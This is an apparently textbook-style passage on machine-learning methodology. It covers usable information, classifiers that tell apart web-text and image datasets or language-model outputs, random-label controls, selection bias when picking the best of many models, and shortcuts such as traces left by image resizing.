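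When V contains every possible model, usable information equals mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to show why mutual information can mislead. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is almost useless to anyone else. Decrypting the message creates usable information, whereas no processing can increase mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about data inside a network, where a label stored in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information but low usable information.

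If inputs and labels are independent, the usable information is zero for every family. This agrees with the earlier proof that no model can be expected to beat chance on labels drawn at random for each example.

Held-out accuracy gives a minimum for usable information. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on two equally common classes. If it gives each of its answers a probability of 0.9, its average cost is

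−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Guessing has a loss of 1 bit, so any model family that contains this classifier can use at least 0.53 bits, apart from sampling error. A low score doesn't set a maximum, because another model might do better. Trying more models can raise the known minimum, but it can't prove that there is no more usable information.

A richer family can also be harder to use in practice. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from a sample with an error that depends on the family's Rademacher complexity. They note that a family that is too complex could overfit, while one that is too simple may be unable to express the relationship between input and label.

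### Three collections of web text

C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb are large collections of text for training language models. Their makers built them by filtering and removing duplicates from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in similar ways. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) tested whether a classifier could tell which collection a text came from.

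Their standard classifier was a transformer with 160 million parameters, already trained to predict text. They trained it further on 160 million tokens from each collection and tested it on 8,192 new texts from each. It was right 74.76% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. With 24,576 test texts, the standard error of a chance-level score is about 0.3 points, so luck could not explain a lead of 41 points. By the reasoning above, this kind of model can use at least 0.52 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the collection.

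Two machine learning researchers tried the easier task of telling C4 from FineWeb after looking at several texts from each. Their average accuracy was 63%, compared with 88% for the classifier. Judging by the human results alone, the difference between the collections would have seemed slight.

Mansour and Heckel then tried transformer classifiers with 25, 87, 160 and 410 million parameters. The accuracy of the smallest and largest differed by only 0.56 points. Each score has a standard error of about 0.28 points, so even that gap could be mostly noise. Much of the smallest model consists of tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. Without these tables, the range of sizes is proportionally even wider, from about 5 million to 300 million parameters.

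This flat curve comes from four models with the same basic design, and it does not isolate the effect of size, because the larger models had also seen more text before the experiment. It also does not show that large models resist memorization. Each model saw its training data only once, so it had little opportunity to memorize anything, whatever its capacity. The image networks that memorized random labels needed dozens of passes.

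The pretraining is a possible weakness because its text came from C4, one of the three collections the classifier had to tell apart. Mansour and Heckel kept this text from overlapping with the texts in the experiment, but the model may still have learned C4's style. A classifier they trained from scratch reached 71.59%, so at most about three points of the accuracy depended on pretraining.

Changing the design made more difference. LLM2Vec, a text encoder built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, reached 82% accuracy after training on 80 million tokens per collection, while the 160-million-parameter transformer reached 73% with the same amount of data. The two models differ in size, pretraining and whether they read each text in both directions at once, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. But the collections clearly differ by more than the flat curve suggested. Quadrupling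 the standard amount of training data added only 0.82 points, so more data would not have revealed this either.

BERT, a smaller model that also reads in both directions, did about as well as the standard transformer. FastText, a fast, shallow network, did clearly worse than both.

When Mansour and Heckel froze the pretrained transformer and trained only a linear layer on top, accuracy was 33.18%, which is chance. The information may have been present in a form that a linear layer could not use, but the result may have more to do with how the layer was trained. The score is suspiciously low because word counts alone can tell C4 from FineWeb 63% of the time, and a pretrained model's activations should retain at least that much information.

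Short passages also limit accuracy because they offer few clues. When Mansour and Heckel joined texts from the same collection into passages of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose to 95.18%. Small differences add up over a longer passage, as they did with the 25 photographic cues.

A stronger classifier can also overturn a negative result. Mansour and Heckel trained the 160-million-parameter transformer to tell apart answers written by two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Its error was 48.7%, no better than guessing. LLM2Vec's error on the same answers was 30%. With 400 test answers from each language model, chance can't explain that improvement. A researcher who used only the smaller classifier could have reported that the two models' answers were indistinguishable.

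### Naming the language model behind a text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, studied the same kind of task on a larger scale. They gave language models the same prompts and trained classifiers to identify which model wrote each response, using 10,000 responses per model for training and 1,000 for testing. The three groups of models were five chat models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek), four smaller models trained to follow instructions, and the base versions of those four, which had learned only to continue text.

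They built the classifier on five pretrained text encoders of different ages and designs. They also tried logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs, giving less weight to those that occur in many responses.

| Classifier | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four base models (chance 25%) | Four instruction-following models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 85.5% | not reported | 83.7% |
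| T5 | 90.5% | 67.9% | 89.8% |
| ELMo | 90.8% | 69.8% | 91.0% |
| BERT | 91.1% | 66.0% | 91.5% |
| GPT-2 | 92.1% | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| LLM2Vec | 97.1% | 87.3% | 96.3% |

On the chat models, the five encoders scored between 90.5% and 97.1%. Logistic regression is a more useful comparison because it has no pretraining and almost no access to word order. It still reaches 85.5%, so most of the accuracy must be available from word choice alone. Sun and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling the words in each response, after which LLM2Vec still scored 88.9%. The classifiers agree so well because they can all easily use word choice.

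The base models are harder to tell apart, and the choice of encoder matters much more for them. BERT and LLM2Vec score 6 points apart on the chat models but 21 points apart on the base models. Someone who tested only BERT would greatly underestimate how much the base models differ. The range of scores across classifiers therefore depends on the task as well as the classifiers.

Sun and colleagues also ran a comparison in which they expected little difference. They generated answers from a single language model using four decoding methods, which are rules for choosing each next token from the probabilities the model assigns. They then trained LLM2Vec to tell the answers apart, two methods at a time. Accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%, with chance at 50%. The encoder that scored 97.1% on the chat models evidently does not reach high accuracy on every pair of text sets.

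Decoding methods do change what a model writes, so this is not quite a test on data without real structure. The score was highest when comparing a method that always picks the most probable token with one that picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. Accuracy was 37.9% when the task was to identify which of five levels of randomness had produced a response. That is almost twice the chance level of 20%, though Sun and colleagues call it marginally better than chance. Pseudo-datasets, made by randomly dividing one model's responses, would have been a stricter comparison.

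### Are the models different enough?

Agreement between models is more convincing if they could easily have disagreed, so agreement among four sizes of one transformer with similar training is weak evidence. Even models that look different may have learned from similar data with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two language models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random.

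It therefore helps to choose models that each lack something the score might depend on, since this tests particular explanations in a way that five similar networks would not. If a researcher suspects that a score depends on pretraining, she can train a model from scratch, as Mansour and Heckel did. If she thinks it reflects grammar or argument, she can try a model that uses only word frequencies. In the EEG dispute, the most informative variation was the LSTM that scored almost as well with a single millisecond of signal.

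### The best of twenty models

Trying many models also brings back the risk of reporting only the luckiest one. Suppose a researcher has 40 test cases, 20 from each class, and the classes do not differ at all. She tries twenty models, each of which guesses independently. By the binomial test, a single model has a 4% chance of getting at least 26 cases right, which is 65%. The chance that all twenty fall short is about 0.96²⁰, or 44%, so there is a 56% chance that at least one reaches 65%. If she reports only that model, her readers will see a p-value of 0.04 and probably believe the result.

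To keep the risk of a false success below 5%, she would have to require at least 30 correct answers (75%) from the best of the twenty models. More test cases also help, as they did with the coin flippers.

These figures assume independent models. At the other extreme, twenty identical models would produce a false success only 4% of the time, because they would all give the same result. Real models are usually somewhere in between. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent.

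Mania and colleagues show that this similarity reduces the risk of choosing a model that scored well by luck. For models with the average accuracy of those 66 and a test set of 50,000 images, a standard bound guarantees with 95% probability that up to 257,397 models will all score within one point of their true accuracy, as long as nobody uses the test set to design them. Taking similarity into account allows about four times as many. But similarity also makes agreement between models less informative, since 66 similar models provide much less evidence than 66 independent ones.

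This protection may fail when there is no real structure to learn. The ImageNet classifiers are similar partly because they have all learned something true about the same images. Attri and Guth found that networks which had memorized random labels disagreed with each other on new images. So if the labels are meaningless, twenty networks may behave much like twenty independent guessers, and the 56% may be close to the truth.

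Choosing the best of many classifier settings can inflate accuracy even when each setting is tested with cross-validation. In *I tried a bunch of things*, Hosseini, Powell and colleagues (2020) shuffled the labels of EEG recordings so that the labels had no real relationship to the recordings. They then used cross-validation on half of the participants to test 40 settings (four types of classifier, each with ten strengths of regularization) and picked the best. Over about a thousand repetitions, the winning setting scored systematically better on the participants used to choose it than on the other half. Each round of cross-validation kept training and test examples apart, but the researchers had used the test results to choose the winner.

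The most direct remedy is a final test set that nobody uses until all the choices are made. Hosseini and colleagues call it a lock box. If the researcher with twenty models tests only her winner on 40 fresh cases, her risk of seeing 65% by chance falls back to 4%. If she tests all twenty on the fresh cases and reports the best, the risk is 56% again. The same problem arises if she looks at the result, adjusts the model and tests it again, because the lock box has then become part of model selection.

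A lock box also makes it fair to compare models with very different capacities. *Predicting recovery following stroke* divided its patients into five groups, used four for training and model selection, and kept the fifth as a lock box. Complex models can fit more of the noise in their training data, but this gives them no advantage on patients held out from both steps. The study could therefore fairly compare a simple logistic regression with a deep image network.

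A small study has little data to set aside. One alternative is nested cross-validation, in which the researcher repeats the whole search on the training part of each split and tests the best model on the part left out. She can also run a permutation test that repeats the whole search after every shuffle of the labels. The simplest option is to report all twenty scores. Readers who see one score of 65% and nineteen near 50% are unlikely to be misled by the highest one.

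None of this removes a flaw that the lock box shares with the rest of the data, such as a giveaway pixel in every picture. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* also recommends external validation, or testing on a different dataset. This is more likely to expose such a cue, because another laboratory's software may not produce it.

### What a curve of accuracy against size suggests

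Researchers who vary a model's size often plot its held-out accuracy against its number of parameters. The curve may stay level, rise or fall. Each shape has an obvious interpretation and at least one alternative.

If accuracy stays level as models grow, this suggests that the smallest model already has enough capacity to use whatever the larger ones use. But the models may all be limited by the same design or by too little training data, or they may all rely on the same simple cue, like the networks trained on Shah and colleagues' artificial data, which used none of the better features. In the web text experiment, accuracy was level from 25 to 410 million parameters, yet it was considerably higher with LLM2Vec. Accuracy that stays at chance is ambiguous in the same way. Trying a very different model is a better test than adding another size of the same one.

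A curve that stays flat as models grow is also poor evidence that larger models lack the capacity to memorize. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites recent work in which larger networks often favoured simpler solutions despite their greater capacity. This preference helps prevent overfitting.

Accuracy that rises with model size suggests that the data contain structure that small models cannot use, as in the exclusive-or case, but a larger model may also be better at exploiting a flaw in the test. Suppose that two equally common classes do not differ, so there is nothing to learn, and that 20% of the test examples are copies of training examples. A model too small to memorize anything scores 50% on average. A model that memorizes the whole training set gets all of the copies right and about half of the rest, so it scores 20% +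 40% = 60% on average. To check for this, the researcher can remove the copies, or draw one random label for each distinct example and give its copies the same label. If the larger model still does better on the random labels, it is benefiting from memorized copies.

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites a finding that increasing a model's size can also make it rely more on irrelevant cues when these carry more signal than the intended ones. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) found on partly artificial data that networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training set grows. In their theory, networks switch once the improvement in prediction outweighs the added complexity of the rule. The new features are not always better, since some complex cues are also unreliable. Accuracy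 can therefore rise while the classifier changes which features it relies on, and the accuracy curve alone won't show that change.

If accuracy falls as the model gets larger, this suggests overfitting, especially when there are few training examples. It could also be due to poor training, since using the same learning rate and number of passes for every model may suit the small ones but leave the large ones half trained. In most designs, a larger network could copy a smaller one by setting its extra weights to zero, so a lower score cannot mean that the larger network has less information available to it. Training accuracy helps to separate the two explanations. A large model that overfits will fit its training examples at least as well as a small one does, while a half-trained model will do worse on both training and test examples.

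## Telling image collections apart: both checks in one study

In 2011, Torralba and Efros asked whether image datasets represent the visual world or only themselves. They took twelve datasets popular in object recognition. Most of their creators had tried to collect varied pictures, so in theory guessing which dataset a picture comes from should be hard. Torralba and Efros reduced each picture to simple features, such as a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail or counts of local edge patterns, and trained linear classifiers on 1,000 pictures from each dataset. The best classifier named the source of 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% by chance, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training pictures. Researchers now call this task dataset classification.

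Some of the result is unsurprising, since some datasets concentrated on city scenes and others on countryside or single objects. But when Torralba and Efros cut out only the cars from five datasets, a classifier still named the source 61% of the time, with chance at 20%. One dataset preferred side views, another had many racing cars, and in a third, small objects often hid part of the car. These habits matter to anyone who trains on one dataset and hopes to use the result elsewhere. Programs that learned to pick out pictures containing cars averaged 53.4% on test pictures from their own dataset and 27.5% on pictures from the others. (The measure was average precision, which is high when a program ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them.)

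Datasets have since become far larger, and their makers have tried to make them more diverse. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment with modern datasets and networks. They checked the result by varying the architecture and running a random-label control.

### A million pictures from each collection

Liu and He's main task used three collections. YFCC has 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned pictures from around the internet, and DataComp has a billion captioned pictures from Common Crawl. They randomly drew a million training images and 10,000 validation images from each collection, and used the validation images as the held-out set. They trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with 27 million parameters, to identify which collection a single image came from. Before testing, they scaled each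 image so its shorter side was 256 pixels and cut out the central 224-by-224 square, so the network had no access to the image's original size or shape.

The network was right 84.7% of the time. If it had been guessing among three equally common classes, its score on 30,000 images would have had a standard error of

√(⅓ × ⅔ / 30,000) ≈ 0.0027, or 0.27 percentage points.

The real score is 51 points above chance, or about 190 standard errors. Picking the best of many attempts would not explain that gap, because the best of a thousand networks guessing at random should score only about 34%.

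Liu and He also tried three other collections: WIT, from Wikipedia; LAION, also from Common Crawl; and ImageNet. Across the 20 possible combinations of three from the six collections, accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, and 16 combinations exceeded 80%. The other four are the only ones that contain both DataComp and LAION. These two collections have the same source, and the makers of both used the same model, CLIP, to select images that matched their captions well. A classifier that always recognized the third collection but guessed between these two would score ⅓ + ⅔ × ½, or 66.7%, and the four scores lie between 62.8% and 72.1%. So accuracy drops when two collections have similar origins, as one would expect if the classifier is detecting real differences.

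Even so, DataComp and LAION are not identical. The network scored 72.1% on these two collections and YFCC together. If it classified every YFCC image correctly, it was right on (72.1 − 33.3)/66.7, or 58%, of the DataComp and LAION images. Any mistakes on YFCC would make that figure higher.

A harder test used ImageNetV2, whose creators tried to reproduce the way ImageNet's validation images were collected. The two sets look very similar, but a network trained on 8,000 images from each told them apart 81.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. By the formula for two classes, their total variation distance is at least about 0.64, so evidently substantial real differences remained between the sets despite the careful copying of the collection procedure.

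People find the main task difficult. Liu and He asked 20 machine learning researchers to classify 100 images each from YFCC, CC and DataComp. They could browse labelled training images for as long as they liked. They averaged 45.4% accuracy, and only two exceeded 50%. The 14 who had worked in computer vision did no better than the others. Some participants noticed that DataComp has many white backgrounds and product pictures, which helps a little, but many of the clues they mentioned, such as the presence of people, occur in all three collections.

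The comparison with the network is not quite fair, because the network trained on three million images, far more than a person would browse. When trained on only 10,000 images per collection without augmentation, ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 43.2%, slightly below the human average.

### Five designs and one very small network

Liu and He repeated the main task with five networks of different generations.

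| Network | Held-out accuracy (chance 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.8% |
| VGG-16 | 83.5% |
| ViT-S | 82.4% |
| AlexNet | 77.8% |

ViT-S is a transformer that cuts the image into patches, while the other four models are convolutional. ResNet-50 has shortcut connections that carry signals past some of its layers, and VGG-16 does not, but their scores differ by only 0.3 points. None of these components is necessary for telling the collections apart. Only AlexNet, the oldest of the five, scores clearly lower than the others.

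They also changed the width and depth of ConvNeXt. A version with only 7,000 parameters, nearly 4,000 times fewer than ConvNeXt-Tiny, still scored 72.4%. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024), which used a shorter training schedule, also found that accuracy changed little with size among larger networks, from 79.9% at 4.8 million parameters to 81.7% at 27.8 million.

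The small network is too small to memorize its training set. A random choice among three labels contains log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, so three million such labels contain about 4.75 million bits. The network's seven thousand 32-bit parameters hold 224,000 bits, less than a twentieth of that.

A network could still memorize part of the set. If it used all its bits to store labels exactly, it could store about 141,000 of them, and by guessing the rest it would get 36.5% of the training labels right. Storing a little information about every label would work better, but there is a limit to this too. Take any one setting of the parameters, chosen before anyone draws the random labels. The probability that it matches at least a share a of n labels, where a is above one third, is at most 2^(−nD), with

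D = log₂ 3 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) − (1 − a).

There are at most 2^224,000 settings, so the probability that any of them does this well is at most 2^(224,000 − nD). For n = 3,000,000 and a = 0.49, D is about 0.07525 and nD is about 225,800, so the probability is less than 1 in 2^1,700. In practice, no network of this size could fit more than 49% of the labels if they were random. A training accuracy well above 49% would therefore be evidence of real structure, even without a held-out set.

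The count of bits rules out wholesale memorization only in the small network. Even at the 3.83 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in small language models, ConvNeXt-Tiny could store over 100 million bits in its 27 million parameters.

Memorizing arbitrary labels cannot raise held-out accuracy in either network, so the count is mainly useful for guarding against leakage through near-duplicates. Flickr users often upload many pictures of one holiday, and shops reuse the same product photograph, so a large network might identify the source of a validation picture because it has memorized a very similar training picture.

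The small network could memorize the source of at most 141,000 pictures or groups of similar pictures, and probably far fewer. At 3.83 bits per parameter, the limit would be about 17,000. Unless the three million images fall into a fairly small number of groups that look alike, most of the network's 72.4% accuracy must come from broader patterns. Testing a small network therefore removes memorization as a possible explanation for most of the accuracy, which testing five networks with plenty of room to memorize could not have done.

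The small network's success also means that much of the difference between the collections is easy to find. By the earlier calculation for usable information, its accuracy implies that it can use at least 0.46 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the source, compared with at least 0.81 bits for ConvNeXt-Tiny. A simple cue would produce this pattern. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) calls it paradoxical that such a small network beats people by 27 points on a task that supposedly requires understanding the pictures.

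### Splitting one collection into three

For a random-label control, Liu and He drew three random sets of images from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. The sets differ only by chance, so the network must memorize which image belongs to which set to fit the training labels.

With 100 or 1,000 images per set, training accuracy reached 100%, with or without data augmentation. With 10,000, it reached 100% without augmentation, but training with augmentation failed. With 100,000, training failed either way. Accuracy on new images stayed near 33% throughout.

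The 33% accuracy was almost certain in advance. An image's pseudo-dataset is independent of its appearance, so by the proof given earlier, no network can be expected to classify more than one in three new images correctly. We therefore learn little from the result about the networks or the real collections. The check could still have exposed a fault in the experiment, such as some training images also being in the validation set with the same labels.

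The pseudo-dataset control could not have exposed the problem of similar pictures. It assigned each YFCC image separately, so two photographs of the same wedding usually ended up in different pseudo-datasets. Recognizing the wedding would not help a network with this task, but it would help with the real one, where both photographs have the label YFCC. The EEG experiments exposed the same weakness in example-level random labels. A stricter control would assign all of a photographer's pictures to the same pseudo-dataset before splitting them into training and validation images. Accuracy above 33% would then mean that the network can recognize photographers or their subjects. If accuracy stayed at 33%, this kind of leakage would be an unlikely explanation for the YFCC results.

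The training accuracies are more informative, especially when compared with the results for the real collections. In the table, "full augmentation" means random cropping, random changes to the image, and two methods that blend or splice pairs of images and their labels.

| Images per collection | Augmentation | Held-out accuracy, real collections | Training accuracy, pseudo-datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
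| 10,000 | None | 43.2% | 100% |
| 10,000 | Full | 72.4% | Training failed |
| 100,000 | None | 71.9% | Training failed |
| 100,000 | Full | 80.1% | Training failed |
| 1,000,000 | None | 76.8% | Not reported |
| 1,000,000 | Full | 84.7% | Not reported |

On the real collections, more images and stronger augmentation both make the training set harder to memorize, yet accuracy on new images rises. Neither change would have improved accuracy on new images if the network were only memorizing. At a million images, the blending methods made no real difference, since random cropping and random changes alone gave 85.0%.

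The two rows with 10,000 images give the clearest comparison, because the number of original pictures is the same. Without augmentation, the network could fit arbitrary labels on a set of this size, and it scored only 10 points above chance on the real task. With augmentation, it could not fit arbitrary labels, and its score on the real task was 29 points higher. This looks like ordinary overfitting that augmentation largely prevented. The improvement shouldn't be credited entirely to blocking memorization, because augmentation also teaches a network that a cropped or recoloured picture still has the same source, which is useful in itself.

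### Why training failed

Zhang and colleagues' network fitted 95% of more than a million random ImageNet labels, so it is odd that ConvNeXt-Tiny failed to fit 300,000 images with only three possible labels.

Storage is not the explanation, because 300,000 three-way labels contain about 475,000 bits, which is less than 0.02 bits for each of ConvNeXt-Tiny's parameters. By comparison, random labels for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, contain almost 13 million bits.

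The training procedure is a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues had turned off all explicit regularization, the additions to training meant to discourage overfitting. When they turned weight decay back on, the network fitted 87.81% of the random ImageNet labels, and with both weight decay and dropout, 91.18%. They used no augmentation in these runs. Their small AlexNet could not fit random CIFAR-10 labels at all with weight decay.

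Liu and He's standard recipe includes weight decay and label smoothing, which trains the network to give each image's label a probability slightly below 1. They do not describe a separate recipe for the pseudo-datasets, so these settings probably stayed on in the runs without augmentation. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) found that weight decay, label smoothing and dropout each reduce how well random labels can be predicted from a network's features. Mixup, one of the blending methods in Liu and He's augmentation, also reduced memorization but did not eliminate it.

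Augmentation makes the task harder still, because the network has to give the same arbitrary label to every altered copy of an image, but the task remains possible. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on random CIFAR-10 labels with strong augmentation. The network seemed to make no progress for about 3,000 passes over the data and then rapidly began to fit the labels, so anyone who stopped after 2,000 passes would have recorded a failure.

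It is less clear that Liu and He stopped too early. Their standard schedule shows the network about 384 million images regardless of the training set's size, which would be nearly 13,000 passes over three sets of 10,000 images. The 3,000 passes in the CIFAR-10 experiment amounted to 150 million images. Liu and He also report that the failed runs were unstable and that the training loss did not fall, so a lower learning rate might have helped. A larger network might also have succeeded, since Arpit and colleagues found that small networks take longer to fit noise.

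The network might still be able to memorize 300,000 labels under a different recipe. But capacity, as defined earlier, depends on the training procedure, and the relevant procedure is the one that produced the 84.7%. With full augmentation, that procedure could fit 3,000 arbitrary labels but not 30,000. The real experiment used three million images, so if the recipe was the same, the network cannot have fitted its training set mainly by memorizing it, which we could not learn from the held-out score alone.

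The network may still have memorized some images. Becker and colleagues tested for this in networks trained on true labels. They gave every ImageNet training image a second, random label and added a single layer to predict it from the network's final features. Errors on the random labels changed only this layer, so the rest of the network learned only from the true labels. By the end of training, the added layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The same layer failed on an untrained network, so training on the true labels had made the features more useful for telling individual images apart.

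That network had a held-out accuracy of about 67% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it had learned a lot that applied to new images while also retaining details of its training images. When Becker and colleagues penalized features that helped to predict the random labels, held-out accuracy rose by 1.5 points. The same penalty lowered held-out accuracy for a different network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. High held-out accuracy is evidence that a score does not come from memorization, but the network may still have memorized some of its training data.

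### Are the patterns about what the pictures show?

In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, Liu and He write that the classifier could learn "semantic features that are generalizable and transferable," and that memorization cannot explain this. Semantic features concern what a picture shows, such as a wedding or a kitchen, rather than how the file was compressed. The case against memorization is very strong. But a classifier that relied entirely on compression traces would also do well on new images, work with five architectures and improve with more data, so none of the results so far establishes that the features are semantic.

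Liu and He looked for such traces by damaging the images in ways that should remove the traces. They applied one kind of damage at a time to both the training and validation images, and trained a new network each time.

| Damage to the images | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| Strong colour changes | 80.2% |
| Strong random noise | 75.1% |
| Strong blur | 78.1% |
| Reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 78.4% |
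| Reduced to 32 by 32 pixels | 68.4% |

The collections remain easy to tell apart even at 32 by 32 pixels, about a fiftieth of the usual number. Liu and He conclude that low-level traces are not mainly responsible for the accuracy. The experiment makes some explanations unlikely, such as that the accuracy depends entirely on exact colour values. But a network that loses one cue can learn to use another. If compression traces and white backgrounds were each enough for 75% accuracy, removing either would lower accuracy only slightly, and we could not tell from the small drop how much the original network had relied on it. Some traces may also survive all of these treatments. Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that resizing an image leaves such a trace of its original resolution.

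Another experiment used a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, trained without the collection labels. Liu and He froze this network and trained only a linear layer on top to predict which collection an image came from. Accuracy was 76.2% with an autoencoder trained on ImageNet, which was not one of the three collections, and 78.4% with one trained on images from the three collections. The same kind of network trained in full on the collection labels reached 82.9%.

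The linear layer has only about 2,300 adjustable numbers, fewer than the smallest ConvNeXt and too few to memorize three million labels. The features that distinguish the collections must already have been in the frozen network, which was trained for a different task, reconstructing pixels. That task requires information about texture and sharpness as well as objects. The result is therefore further evidence against memorization, but it is compatible with the classifier using either object features or texture and sharpness.

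The most direct evidence that the network learns semantic features comes from testing it on object recognition. Liu and He trained a network to identify which collection an image came from, froze it, and trained a linear layer on top to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights. Adding WIT as a fourth collection raised accuracy to 34.2%, and using all six gave 34.8%. The network therefore learned features that help recognize objects, though they were much less useful than those from methods designed to learn general features, which reached 68.0% and 76.7%.

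Meaningless labels can have the same effect, which makes this less convincing. In the experiment by Anagnostidis and colleagues, the network that fitted random CIFAR-10 labels had learned useful features. They classified each test image by finding the training images with the most similar features and looking up those images' true labels. This worked for 76.2% of test images, compared with 40.6% for an untrained network and 12.4% for a network that had memorized random labels without augmentation. The random labels contained no information about the pictures, but to give every altered copy of a picture the same label, the network had to learn features that cropping and recolouring don't change. Those features also help in recognizing objects.

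Liu and He also trained with augmentation, so some of the rise from 6.7% to 27.7% could have the same origin. They report that classifying pseudo-datasets produced no transferable features, but this does not rule that out, because the only pseudo-dataset runs that fitted their labels with augmentation used 3,000 images or fewer. The network that reached 27.7% had trained on images from three huge collections. A fair comparison would need a network that had fitted arbitrary labels on a large, augmented training set, and every attempt to train one in their experiments failed.

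## Real differences that are not the ones intended

Liu and He trained networks to tell YFCC, CC and DataComp apart. The networks learned real differences between the three collections, but these differences may have had little to do with what the pictures show.

### Why a shortcut passes both checks

A shortcut is a real dependence between inputs and labels, so drawing a random label for each example removes it and accuracy falls to chance, as with the hospital tokens. (Group-level random labels can expose some shortcuts, such as the time of an EEG recording.)

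Shortcuts are also often simple, so models of many designs find them, as with the giveaway pixel. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a cue predicts the label from how easily a model can pick it up, and finds that ease can outweigh predictive value. According to its theory, a nonlinear network with one hidden layer inevitably has this preference, but a linear model does not. Adding a linear model to the comparison might therefore help expose a shortcut, but another deep network probably won't.

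Zeng and colleagues ran versions of both checks on pictures reduced to a single kind of information. In one experiment they replaced every picture with a flat patch of its average colour. Four networks, with between 4.8 and 27.8 million parameters, then named the right collection 47.9% to 48.0% of the time, where chance is 33.3%. Their accuracies were nearly identical even though they had only one colour per picture to use.

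The random-label check used YFCC pictures reduced to outlines, or to labelled boxes around objects, and divided into three pseudo-datasets. Without augmentation, the network fitted the arbitrary labels with 10,000 pictures per set but not with 100,000, and it scored 33% on new pictures, the chance rate. Liu and He had found the same with whole photographs, so the control cannot show whether a classifier is using outlines alone or the whole photograph.

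### The meaningful and the incidental part of a picture

Saleknia and Sabokrou treat each picture as a pair (S, N). S is the meaningful part, which for them covers objects, scenes, actions and composition. N is the incidental part, such as resolution, compression and colour statistics. Write pᵢ(s, n) for the probability that a picture from collection i has meaningful part s and incidental part n. If the collections are equally common, the best classifier picks the collection with the largest pᵢ(s, n). To measure differences in content alone, we would need a classifier that picks the largest

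pᵢ(s) = Σ pᵢ(s, n), summed over all n.

Suppose 60% of the pictures in collection A and 40% of those in B show outdoor scenes, while 90% of A's pictures and 10% of B's were large before resizing. Suppose also that size and scene are unrelated within each collection. A classifier that uses only the scene can be right 60% of the time, and one that uses only the size can be right 90% of the time. A classifier that uses both can still be right only 90% of the time, because size is such strong evidence that the scene never changes the answer. If A and B had the same share of outdoor scenes, the best accuracy would still be 90%.

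The best accuracy on whole pictures is at least as high as the best accuracy on their content, S, because a classifier can ignore N. The best accuracy on whole pictures therefore sets an upper limit on how different the content can be, but no lower limit. There is no simple way to calculate the accuracy for S alone, because pictures don't come with S and N separated, and the line between them isn't always clear. A white background, for example, is part of a photograph's composition but also changes its average colour.

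### Traces of the original size

Saleknia and Sabokrou suspected that the networks were using the pictures' original size. Very small pictures, around 100 pixels across, come mostly from DataComp, while those around 640 pixels across come more often from CC. The networks receive every picture at 224 by 224 pixels, but resizing leaves traces of the original size. Enlarging a small picture fills in missing pixels from their neighbours, which makes it smooth, while shrinking a large picture packs its detail into fewer pixels.

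They used three networks pretrained on ImageNet: ConvNeXt V2 (convolutional), MViTv2 (a transformer) and EfficientViT (a hybrid of the two). They trained each on 10,000 pictures per collection and tested it on 15,000 more. They then ran three experiments on the role of size.

| | ConvNeXt V2 | EfficientViT | MViTv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal pictures | 84.21% | 85.01% | 86.53% |
| Accuracy after two-step resizing | 70.91% | 71.64% | 68.36% |
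| Accuracy on resizing residuals only | 88.46% | 88.87% | 89.37% |
| 100-pixel textures assigned to DataComp, of 1,000 | 808 | 831 | 746 |
| 640-pixel textures assigned to DataComp, of 1,000 | 226 | 233 | 260 |

The networks also made similar errors. All three did best on YFCC and worst on DataComp, and most of the pictures they got wrong had sizes that are common in more than one collection. This is weak evidence for the size explanation, because networks that relied on content would also make similar errors if DataComp's content overlapped most with that of the other two.

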